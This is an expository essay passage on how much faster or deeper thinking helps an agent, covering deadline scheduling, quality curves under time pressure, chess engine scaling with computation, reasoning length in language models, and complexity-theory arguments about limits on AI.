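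*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the ratio as a²/(a − 1) when each run is a times as long as the one before, so tripling instead of doubling raises it from 4 to 4.5. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) credits a 2003 paper by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing with proving that no schedule on a single processor can do better than 4. Doubling schedules are essentially the only ones that achieve a ratio of 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

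These results are for methods that need to know their time limit in advance and may produce no answer if stopped early. A method that keeps improving the same answer would waste less time because it does not have to start again. Extra processors also help, because they can work on runs of different lengths at the same time. The formula of López-Ortiz and colleagues gives a factor of 4 with one processor, about 2.6 with two and about 1.9 with four.

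A forecast of the deadline also reduces the factor. A medical system, for example, may forecast that a doctor will consult it shortly before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that the agent can time its runs so that one finishes exactly at the forecast deadline. The factor is then 2 if the forecast is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. An agent willing to risk a factor of 4.5 can get 1.5 when the forecast is right. But if the deadline falls even slightly before the forecast, the long run is incomplete and the factor can return to its worst-case value. Planning to finish 10 per cent early protects against a deadline that comes slightly early, and raises the factor under a correct forecast only from 2 to about 2.2.

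So an agent that doesn't know its deadline needs a machine at most four times as fast to do as well as if it did, provided it starts with the best program for each deadline. If its programs need a machine k times as fast to match the best ones, it needs a machine at most 4k times as fast. For example, an agent with the best programs and a machine 1,000 times as fast as a rival's can do at least as well without knowing the deadline as it could if it knew the deadline exactly but had a machine only 250 times as fast as the rival's.

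A limited loss of speed can mean a large loss of quality. On the original machine, the doubling program finishes the 2-second rule at second 2 and the 7-second rule only at second 11. If the signal comes at second 7, the agent gets 0.2, whereas an agent that knew the deadline would get 0.7. If the signal comes at second 11 or later, the agent loses nothing by not knowing the deadline. The effect of a fourfold difference in speed on utility depends on the shape of the quality curve near the deadline.

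### Knowing when to stop

The doubling program never stops by itself, so the agent needs some way to know when to act. When the deadline is uncertain, the signal that it has arrived is enough. With a fixed time cost there is no signal, and the right time to stop depends on that cost. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program a target, the quality that a program built for that time cost would reach. Like Simon's house seller, the agent accepts the first answer that meets its target. On a fast enough machine, it does so no later than the specially built program would.

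But whoever sets the target has to know something about how much harm delay does and what quality the agent can reach. The guarantee also does not cover deadlines that arrive without warning, as when a rival publishes first. The agent then has to decide in advance when to act, and a fast machine helps only because the agent loses less by acting early.

A signal is also useless to a program that responds badly to it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted language models working on mathematics and programming problems. Later interruptions produced better answers, as expected from a rising quality curve. But some models that had to answer immediately went on reasoning in the space for the answer. When told only to hurry up, the models did about as well as usual on easy tasks, but on harder ones some stopped reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the space they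 had left. Unlike Russell and Subramanian's agent, these models did not always have their best answer so far ready to use.

### How far the guarantees go

A faster machine can never worsen the best result an agent can achieve, as long as the agent can idle. The agent can run the old program and wait whenever it gets ahead of the old machine, so it behaves exactly as it did before. This assumes that waiting carries no penalty and that the environment does not react to the machine itself.

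Other agents might react to an agent's faster machine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that essentially cooperative play can also be an equilibrium if the players' memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds. More memory can therefore leave both players worse off. Neyman's theorem is about memory, but a faster machine could do similar harm if it changed how rivals behave.

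A better program can help as much as a faster machine. If one program reaches every level of quality in a quarter of the time another needs, switching to it is equivalent to making the machine four times faster, whatever the deadline. Many improvements are less uniform. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by the performance they can reach with each amount of computation, given the same outside information. One system dominates another if it needs no more computation to match any level of performance the other can reach. But one chess engine may play better with little computation while another plays better with a lot, and then neither dominates. No single multiple of speed describes the difference, because which program is better depends on the time available.

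The theory also doesn't set a rate at which the returns to speed must fall, because the running times and qualities of the rules are inputs to it. If an agent has a rule for every possible running time, then on a machine of speed s with a deadline of d seconds it reaches quality q(sd), where q can be any function that never decreases. It may grow logarithmically, level off, or jump, as when a search finds a proof. If it jumps, a single doubling of speed can turn complete failure into complete success. Russell and Subramanian's theorems hold in all these cases, so only measurements of real agents on real tasks can show which is typical.

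## Does time pressure narrow or widen the gap between a stronger and a weaker thinker?

An assumed quality curve can show how time pressure would affect two agents of different ability, even without measurements. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied a curve on which quality after t seconds of thinking is 1 − e^(−kt), so quality rises from 0 towards 1 ever more slowly. The agent runs an anytime algorithm, a term from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988), which means it can stop at any moment and act on its best answer so far. Each second of delay reduces the agent's payoff by c.

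With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent's best thinking time is 9.16 seconds, which gives a payoff of 0.23 after subtracting the cost of delay. If c doubles, the best thinking time falls to 2.23 seconds and the payoff to 0.02. The payoff of an agent ten times as fast would fall from 0.83 to 0.72, so the added time pressure would widen its lead from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Two agents that differ only in speed

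The result does not hold at every level of time pressure. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent of speed s reaches quality 1 − e^(−st) after t minutes, and that each minute of delay reduces the payoff by c. An agent of speed 1 then reaches a quality of 0.63 after one minute, and an agent of speed 10 reaches the same quality in six seconds.

An agent that thinks for t minutes gets 1 − e^(−st) − ct. Further thought adds quality at the rate se^(−st), which starts at s and falls from there. If s is no greater than c, thinking never pays for itself, so the agent should act at once and get 0. Otherwise it should stop when the rate of gain has fallen to c, which happens at

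t* = ln(s/c)/s.

Its answer then has quality 1 − c/s. Writing r for c/s, the payoff after subtracting the cost of delay is

1 − r + r ln r.

This gives the following results for speeds 1 and 10:

| Time cost per minute | Speed 1: thinking time | Speed 1: payoff | Speed 10: thinking time | Speed 10: payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 minutes | 0.992 | 55 seconds | 0.999 | 0.007 |
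| 0.01 | 4.6 minutes | 0.944 | 41 seconds | 0.992 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 minutes | 0.670 | 28 seconds | 0.944 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 seconds | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 seconds | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for delay is small, both agents get almost the full payoff. As the penalty rises, the slower agent's payoff falls faster at first, and the gap widens until it peaks at about 0.70, when the penalty is 0.77 per minute. At a penalty of 1, the slower agent stops thinking and its payoff is zero. Beyond that, the gap equals the faster agent's payoff, which reaches zero at a penalty of 10, where thinking is no longer worthwhile for either agent.

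Comparing only the quality of the agents' actions understates the gap. At a cost of 0.1, the slower agent stops at quality 0.90 and the faster one at 0.99, a difference of 0.09, which is about a third of the gap. The rest comes from delay, which subtracts 0.23 from the slower agent's result and 0.05 from the faster one's. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) similarly recommends comparing problem-solving programs on quality and time combined, with each program stopping at its own best time.

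The returns to speed still diminish at a fixed time cost. At a cost of 0.1, agents of speeds 1, 2, 4 and 8 get payoffs of 0.67, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, so successive doublings add 0.13, 0.08 and 0.05. The gap can still widen under time pressure because the payoff depends only on the ratio of time cost to speed, so multiplying the time cost by ten has the same effect on payoffs as making both agents ten times slower. In the table, the faster agent at a cost of 1 gets the same payoff as the slower agent at 0.1. Time pressure therefore moves both agents back to a range where speed matters more. Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 at a cost of 0.5, compared with 0.13 at a cost of 0.1.

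For an agent that is barely fast enough to benefit from thinking, returns to speed increase at first. At a cost of 1, doubling speed from 0.5 to 1 gains nothing, doubling it to 2 gains 0.15, and doubling it again to 4 gains 0.25. The gains from further doublings then start to fall.

An agent's overall advantage depends on the mix of decisions it faces. Horvitz and Breese compare agents by averaging over problems that differ in difficulty and urgency. Suppose nine decisions in ten have a time cost of 0.001 per minute and the other has a time cost of 1 per minute. The faster agent's lead then averages 0.073 per decision, and over 90 per cent of it comes from the urgent decisions.

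### When the stronger thinker is slower

A stronger thinker can also be slower, in which case the deadline determines which thinker does better. Suppose the stronger thinker reaches quality 1 − e^(−t/10) after t minutes, while the weaker but faster one reaches 0.6(1 − e^(−t)). The weaker thinker leads by 0.52 to 0.18 after two minutes, but the stronger one overtakes it at about 9.2 minutes and leads by 0.95 to 0.60 after half an hour.

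With a fixed penalty for each minute of thinking, the deeper agent does better when the penalty is below about 0.0175 per minute, and the shallower agent does better when it is above that. At 0.0175, the deeper agent thinks for 17 minutes and the shallower one for three and a half, and both get a net score of 0.52. The deeper agent has to think well past the 9.2-minute point because its better answer also has to make up for the longer delay. At a penalty of 0.1 per minute, the deeper agent does best not to think at all, while the shallower agent still gets 0.32.

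Time pressure can reverse which thinker does better only if their curves of answer quality over time cross. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program whose answers are at least as good as another's at every moment does at least as well under any distribution of deadlines. But time pressure can shrink a deeper thinker's lead without reversing it. If two agents both have speed 1, but one's answer quality levels off at 1 and the other's at 0.6, the lead is 0.40 with unlimited time, 0.25 after one minute and 0.04 after six seconds.

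Time pressure therefore removes an advantage that depends on long thought, and it can enlarge one that comes from speed. An agent may have both advantages, in which case it resembles Bostrom's quality superintelligence. If the agent that levels off at 1 also has speed 10, its lead over the weaker agent doubles from 0.40 with unlimited time to 0.80 with 19 seconds. The lead falls below 0.40 only when the deadline is shorter than about three and a half seconds.

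Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found that a tight deadline can reverse the ranking of real AI models. The models accepted or rejected samples in a simulated laboratory, which rejected a sample by default if the answer came too late. With 2.1 seconds per decision, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking did best, gaining 0.284 per decision over always rejecting. Claude Opus 5.5, which thought first, gained only 0.047 because most of its answers were late. It would have gained 0.454 if late answers had counted. From 4 seconds on, a more expensive version of Opus with faster output did best. The comparison included many more hard decisions than would normally occur, which probably made thinking look more valuable.

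Thinking improved the results of one smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.123 per decision when it had 60 seconds and by only 0.005 when it had 2.1 seconds.

A simple curve can understate this loss because it treats every problem as equally hard. In a separate test with a 2.1-second deadline, Haiku's late answers after thinking would have gained 0.25 on average, while its on-time answers gained 0.05. Almost all the on-time answers involved no thinking, even though thinking mode was on. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of all answers predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but Haiku gained only 0.023 because the deadline mostly removed the answers for which deep thought was useful.

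### Are newer AI models faster or deeper?

Recent AI models have improved more consistently in how many tasks they can solve than in speed, if speed means how few tokens a model needs to solve a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive models on six benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Later models could solve more of the tasks on all six, and on five they were more reliable at the tasks they could solve. They needed fewer tokens on only four.

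Tight token budgets make newer and older models look more alike. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models, and widened the gap between newer and older models.

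According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more computation score higher at any token budget. Under a short time limit, a smaller model can still score higher, because larger models usually take longer to produce each token. Faster hardware could remove that disadvantage without making the larger model more intelligent.

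### Deadlines and other quality curves

With a deadline instead of a steady penalty for time, the faster agent's lead also grows and then shrinks as the time available gets shorter, as in the earlier example with speeds 1 and 4. On the exponential curve, the agent of speed 10 leads the agent of speed 1 by 0.007 when they have five minutes, by 0.70 when they have 15 seconds and by 0.09 when they have 0.6 seconds. The lead never quite reaches zero, because thinking carries no penalty before the deadline, so the slower agent has no reason to give up.

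The faster agent's lead at any deadline equals what the slower agent would gain from having ten times as long. A shorter deadline therefore widens the lead if the slower agent would gain more from that extra time at short deadlines than at long ones, and narrows it if the gain would be smaller.

On the exponential curve, extra time eventually gains almost nothing because quality cannot exceed 1. Without such a ceiling, time pressure can narrow even an advantage that comes purely from speed. Suppose quality is ln(1 + st), which rises without limit. With a steady time cost, the lead of an agent of speed 10 over an agent of speed 1 approaches 2.3 as the cost falls to zero. It is 2.2 at a cost of 0.1, 1.4 at a cost of 1 and 0.2 at a cost of 5. The widening in the table depends on the slower agent running out of improvements to make when it has plenty of time.

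The gap also depends on how quickly the returns to further thinking diminish. Horvitz and Breese describe another family of curves that includes 1 − 1/(st), which approaches its ceiling more slowly than the exponential. The gap on this curve also rises and then falls as the time cost increases. But at a time cost of 0.001 it is 0.043, about six times the gap on the exponential curve, so a faster agent has a noticeable lead under much milder time pressure.

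Time pressure can bring fast and slow agents closer together on work where scores rise slowly at first. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write data for improving other models, one agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours. On the part of the test where it did worst with 45 minutes, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. An agent that made the same progress four times as fast would lead by 0.36 with a 45-minute deadline. With a quarter of that time, the faster agent would score only 0.18, so it could lead by at most that much. Scores can also level off at longer time limits, as in *ResearchGym* (2026), where AI research agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours.

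Some curves rise in jumps. With the three methods described earlier, for example, doubling the speed helped at some deadlines and not at others. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) reports that programs planning a robot's movements also improve unevenly, because they occasionally find a different kind of route. When a curve rises in jumps, a small change in the deadline could greatly change the gap.

### Outdoing a rival

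With five minutes each, the agent of speed 1 reaches 0.993 and the agent of speed 10 reaches almost exactly 1. If they compete and the better answer always wins, the faster agent wins every contest, even though its lead is tiny.

The size of the lead matters again when chance affects the result. If chance adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the quality of each answer, the faster agent wins 52 per cent of contests with five minutes, over 99 per cent with one minute and about 73 per cent with 0.6 seconds. Its advantage therefore rises and then falls as time gets shorter, as in the table.

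A race may instead go to the first agent with an acceptable answer, in which case the winner depends on the quality required. In the earlier example, the shallower agent reaches quality 0.5 in 1.8 minutes and the deeper one in 6.9, so the shallower agent wins if 0.5 is enough. If the race requires more than 0.6, the deeper agent wins however long it takes, because the shallower agent never reaches that quality.

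Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, found a similar trade-off when language models played the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Making a model respond faster but less accurately first raised its share of wins and then lowered it. In simulated trading, where faster agents got better prices, small models often lost their speed advantage by misreading the market.

Some trading races leave no time for deliberation. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race is worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but the paper estimates that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. A trader that needed a full second of thought to find a better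 strategy would lose all of these races unless it had done the thinking in advance.

An agent can also choose to think for less time because it has a rival. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled scientists who can improve a paper by working on it for longer but risk another team publishing first. They tested the model on research into protein structures, where quality can be measured objectively. Projects at the 90th percentile of scientific potential attracted more competition than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising projects over two months sooner, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which is evidence that competition caused it.

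In Hill and Stein (2023), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the slower team's paper in a race to publish first still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, or 21 per cent fewer than the winner. Scientists in the field expected it to receive 59 per cent fewer. A team that believed this would have reason to cut its work short even when a slower, better paper would have served it well.

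## How quickly do the gains from more thinking fall off?

The advantage a faster or deeper thinker gains depends on the shape of its quality curve, and most of the curves so far were assumed. Two simple models of thinking, one of looking further ahead and one of choosing among more ideas, predict how fast the curve should flatten, and results from chess engines and language models show how fast it does in practice.

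### Looking further ahead

An agent that considers b options at each of d steps has to examine about b^d sequences. With enough computation for N sequences, it can look log N / log b steps ahead, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computation. In the middle of a chess game, a player has about 30 legal moves, so doubling the computation extends the search by a fifth of a half-move (a move by one player), and multiplying it by a thousand extends the search by two half-moves.

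Good engines avoid most of this work by ignoring most moves. The FAQ of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimates that an engine examining every line would get 8 half-moves deep, or perhaps 10. In deep searches, Stockfish 15.1 examines only about 1.5^d positions to look d half-moves ahead. At that rate, doubling the computation adds about 1.7 half-moves of depth, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about 17.

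Multiplying the computation by a given factor adds a fixed number of half-moves to the search depth, whereas a smaller effective branching factor, b, multiplies the depth at every budget. According to *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49. A difference of only 13 per cent in b would produce that ratio. Depth somewhat overstates the improvement, because an engine that ignores more moves can miss good ones, and Stockfish overlooks some short checkmates that a full search would find.

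### Choosing among more ideas

An agent can also produce many ideas and pick the best. If the values of its ideas follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before.

If rare ideas are enormously valuable, the gains from more thinking fall off much more slowly. Suppose the chance that an idea is worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The average idea is worth 2, the best of 10 is worth 5.7 on average, the best of 100 about 18 and the best of 1,000 about 56. The expected best grows roughly with the square root of the number of ideas, so quadrupling the number of ideas roughly doubles it. The writer Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that many intellectual outcomes roughly follow a log-normal distribution,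 which lies between these two cases. A log-normal distribution can arise when success requires several factors that multiply together.

Both calculations assume that the agent can tell which idea is best. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed and the agent's estimates contain random errors as large as the real differences between ideas, the idea it picks out of 100 is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5.

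When returns diminish quickly, it is also hard to make up for worse ideas by having more of them. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed, and a stronger thinker's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than a weaker thinker's. The weaker thinker then needs about 110 ideas (11 times as many) to match the stronger one's best of 10, and about 2,600 (26 times as many) to match its best of 100. In the other distribution, a weaker thinker whose ideas are worth half as much needs only about four times as many, however many the stronger thinker has. So evidence that extra computation helps an agent very little is not evidence that being a better thinker helps very little.

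### What chess engines gain from a doubling

The returns to more thinking are easy to measure in chess, because an engine can play thousands of games against copies of itself that have less time. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, matched copies that looked different numbers of half-moves ahead. A copy that looked four half-moves ahead scored 16 out of 20 points against one that looked three ahead, and a copy that looked five ahead scored 14.5 out of 20 against the one that looked four ahead. Doubling an engine's speed was usually estimated around that time to add 100 Elo points, though Thompson found that the gains began to fall above a rating of about 2000.

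Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured the decline over a much wider range. Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, played against a copy with half as much time per move. That copy then played another with half as much again, and so on for twelve halvings. Each of the earlier matches had 100 games, and the later ones had up to 1,000. The individual results jump around, but averages over three doublings show a clear trend:

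| Positions examined per move | Average Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 21 |

The final doubling gained 14 points, which corresponds to a score of 52 out of 100. That result could easily be chance, but the three doublings before it gained 20, 28 and 35 points. From about a million positions per move onward, each doubling gained less than 70 points. A good desktop processor from 2021 examines a million positions in roughly 15 milliseconds, so the larger gains occur only in extremely fast games.

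How quickly the gains fall off also depends on the engine. Hippke compared his results with an earlier experiment on Houdini 3, in which a doubling gained 303 points at 2,000 positions per move, 136 at 128,000 and 79 at 2 million. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points at about 2 million, although the two engines probably had similar ratings there. Houdini's rating was partly a guess, but the comparison suggests that chess has no single rate of diminishing returns.

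A better program also makes up for a lot of computation. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, running on an ordinary computer from 1994, would have played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him. Hippke estimated that the better software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

### Draws near perfect play

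Ed Schröder, a chess programmer, tested 11 engines of different strengths in 2021. As rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports, the weaker engines gained far more from a doubling of time and drew far fewer games:

| Engine | Approximate rating | Elo gained, 1 to 2 seconds per move | Elo gained, 8 to 16 seconds per move | Draws in the two matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 24 | 84% and 89% |
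| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 54 | 65% and 76% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 71 | 46% and 53% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 112 | 39% and 44% |

Draws limit how large a rating gap can be. If a weaker player can draw 80 per cent of games, even a perfect opponent can win only the other 20 per cent. That gives the opponent an average of 0.6 points per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the weaker player can draw 90 per cent of games, the largest possible lead is about 35 points.

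In Schröder's thread *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the Komodo engines, wrote that he expected the Elo gain per doubling to fall because of draws, even if the ratio of wins to losses stayed the same or rose. In Schröder's matches, Stockfish 14 won about five games for each loss when it had 2 seconds against 1, and about four when it had 16 against 8. Nearly all of the fall in Elo gain, from 38 points to 24, therefore came from the extra draws.

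A comparison of two versions of Stockfish shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Useful data* tested Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings, playing each opening twice so that both engines had White. Stockfish 17 led by 108 Elo points when each engine had 10 seconds per game plus a small increment per move, and by 72 when each had a minute per game. Judged by ratings alone, more time narrowed the gap between the engines.

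But over the same change, Stockfish 17 went from winning about 31 pairs of games for each pair it lost to winning about 103. The rating gap shrank because the share of tied pairs rose from 45 to 62 per cent. When games started from openings that gave one side an advantage, which produce fewer draws, the gap was almost the same at both speeds (165 and 164 points).

The project also estimated that Stockfish 14 would need about 6 times as long to play as well as Stockfish 17 in the 10-second games, and about 16 times as long in the one-minute games. The same pattern appears in the example of the two thinkers with normally distributed ideas. As extra thinking gains less, the weaker engine needs a larger multiple of the time to catch up.

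John Kominek's measurements, in De Billoëz's thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), cover a wider range of speeds. Since Stockfish 12, the rating gaps between versions have been widest when the engines search between about 16,000 and 262,000 positions per move. The gaps shrink with more time, because both sides play too well to lose often, and with much less time, because even the better engine is too weak to exploit its opponent's mistakes. On the exponential curve, a faster thinker's lead also rises and then falls as thinking time increases.

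Kominek also found that measuring an engine only against copies of itself can be misleading. By that method, Stockfish 10 and 11 kept gaining from extra time until their ratings passed 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at about 3600, even though the newer versions would easily beat the older ones. The newer versions gained less partly because their copies with less time could already draw many positions.

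Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, suggests that today's top engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed, but gives no measurements. Another contributor replied that if this were true at every speed, an engine could halve its thinking time repeatedly without playing worse. Blass's claim is more plausible for long games. Schröder (2021), in *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns*, reports a match between two copies of Stockfish 14, one with an hour per game and the other with five minutes. The copy with twelve times as much time won only one of the first 23 games.

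Engines are still improving, however. The Stockfish team reports that Stockfish 19, the current version, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. In April 2026 Stockfish won the final of a leading engine championship 59 to 41, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). That is a lead of about 63 Elo points over an opponent far stronger than any human.

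### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models also tend to gain less from each additional stretch of reasoning. In *MMR-Life* (2026), a test of reasoning about several real-life images at once, models' scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the length of their reasoning. That result compares different models, and those that reasoned for longer may also have been better in other ways. When the same models were allowed to reason for longer, they did no better at inductive reasoning (finding a general rule from particular cases).

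Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it can hide progress, as a high rate of draws can. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of task length, described earlier, have no such limit. For the best models, the estimated length rose by about 57 per cent on average with each doubling of the token budget. The estimates cover only two budgets, so they cannot show whether growth was slowing, but it was much faster than logarithmic growth in accuracy would suggest.

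More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the benefit of increasing the reasoning budget fell as budgets grew, and that longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls.

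Curves of accuracy against reasoning length are easy to misread because models reason for longer about harder problems. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3 per cent right in its third and fourth shortest groups but 44.4 per cent in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4 per cent right in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. DeepSeek-R1's very long answers may be a sign that it is struggling rather than the cause of its mistakes.

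Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hassid and colleagues of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, that models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On 72 per cent of these problems, longer answers were more likely to be wrong. Even this does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model that makes an early mistake may need longer to reach any answer.

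Better evidence comes from experiments that change how long a model thinks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Between the description and the question, they inserted irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When asked to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the mathematical distractions and to about 80 per cent with the code. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

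The effect varied between models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the mathematical distractions and improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better when the team requested more reasoning. But when the team let it decide how long to reason and compared several answers to each puzzle, the answers with longer reasoning were worse. That difference supports the suspicion that models often reason for longer because they are struggling. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find failures, and accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Their results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

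If an agent's answers get worse with more thinking, even when there is no penalty for thinking longer, the agent cannot reliably use its earlier, better answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that models often keep reasoning after they have found a correct solution, and that methods for stopping early use signals such as the model's confidence. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), excessively long reasoning led to repetitive text and lower accuracy. These weaknesses vary a great deal between systems, and a more capable agent need not share them. An agent that knew when to trust its first answer would be more accurate and save time.

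### The argument from computational complexity

Some writers argue that steeply diminishing returns are unavoidable, whatever the agent. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for many important problems it appears to grow exponentially in the worst case. The technologist Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, used such results to argue for limits on what AI can achieve. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes both and reconstructs the reasoning behind their argument, which depends on five premises:

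1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligent AI would change little. Branwen accepts that this conclusion follows but considers each premise questionable or false.

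Branwen first replies that complexity results usually concern the worst case, while agents mostly face typical cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities. Other programs routinely solve logical planning problems with a couple of million conditions, and in extreme cases have solved some with more than 100 million. This reply succeeds against the first two premises as general claims, but it doesn't cover every problem, because cryptographers deliberately choose problems that seem to be hard in typical cases too. Branwen answers that attackers rarely need to solve the mathematical problem, because they can steal a key, exploit a software bug or tamper with the hardware.

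He also points out that an agent seldom needs the exact best answer. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, a program found a route at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Naam's own example was computational chemistry, where exact calculations quickly become impossible, but chemists use approximations. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of many proteins accurately without simulating their physics exactly. His point holds wherever a good approximation exists and is nearly as useful as the best answer. But for some problems, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

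An agent can sometimes also make a hard problem easy by changing it, but only if the agent controls its surroundings. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

Against the third premise, Branwen argues that complexity theory leaves out constant factors. One agent may be thousands of times faster than another because it has better hardware or more efficient code, even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. This advantage helps less the more steeply difficulty grows, and it helps little when the growth is exponential. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, an agent with 1,000 times the computing power can solve problems about 32 times as large. If it takes 2^n steps and the weaker agent can solve problems of size 100, the stronger one can only reach about size 110.

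A better method can help more than extra speed. If it reduces the number of steps for a problem of size n from 2^n to 1.5^n, an agent that could solve problems of size 100 can solve problems of size 171 with the same computing power. Stockfish's selective search has this kind of advantage. The third premise is plausible for agents that differ only in speed and use the same exponential method, but it fails when the more intelligent agent has a better method.

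The fourth premise does not hold generally, because a small problem can still be valuable to solve. A firm that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its delivery routes may gain a large advantage if its profit margin is only a few per cent. The fifth premise does not hold generally either, because small advantages can accumulate over many decisions. Small improvements do not always matter, and in chess they often produce only another draw, but the argument works only if both premises hold generally.

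Computational complexity also cannot explain why, in Myhrvold's version, machines would master chess and Go but not mathematics. He used the games as examples of what AI could already do and hard mathematical problems as examples of what would keep people in work, but the generalised forms of both games are computationally hard too.

These replies refute the claim that complexity theory guarantees a small advantage, but they do not show that the advantage is large. Branwen accepts that returns to computation often diminish, but says that anyone deriving a limit from this has to show how computing power affects capability, and how capability affects economic or military results.

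### Is designing machines like playing chess?

Naam applied the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then, with the same effort, design a mind √2 times as intelligent as those designers, or only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the AI could get an equally intelligent machine by copying itself.

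The calculation also assumes that the amount of effort stays constant. Suppose instead that an AI at intelligence I does I units of work per year, and that reaching that level takes I² units of work in total. The work needed for each further unit of intelligence then grows in proportion to the AI's ability to do it, so intelligence rises by half a unit per year indefinitely, without accelerating or reaching a ceiling.

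The computer scientist Edward Felten made a more careful case in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. It then increases over time T roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

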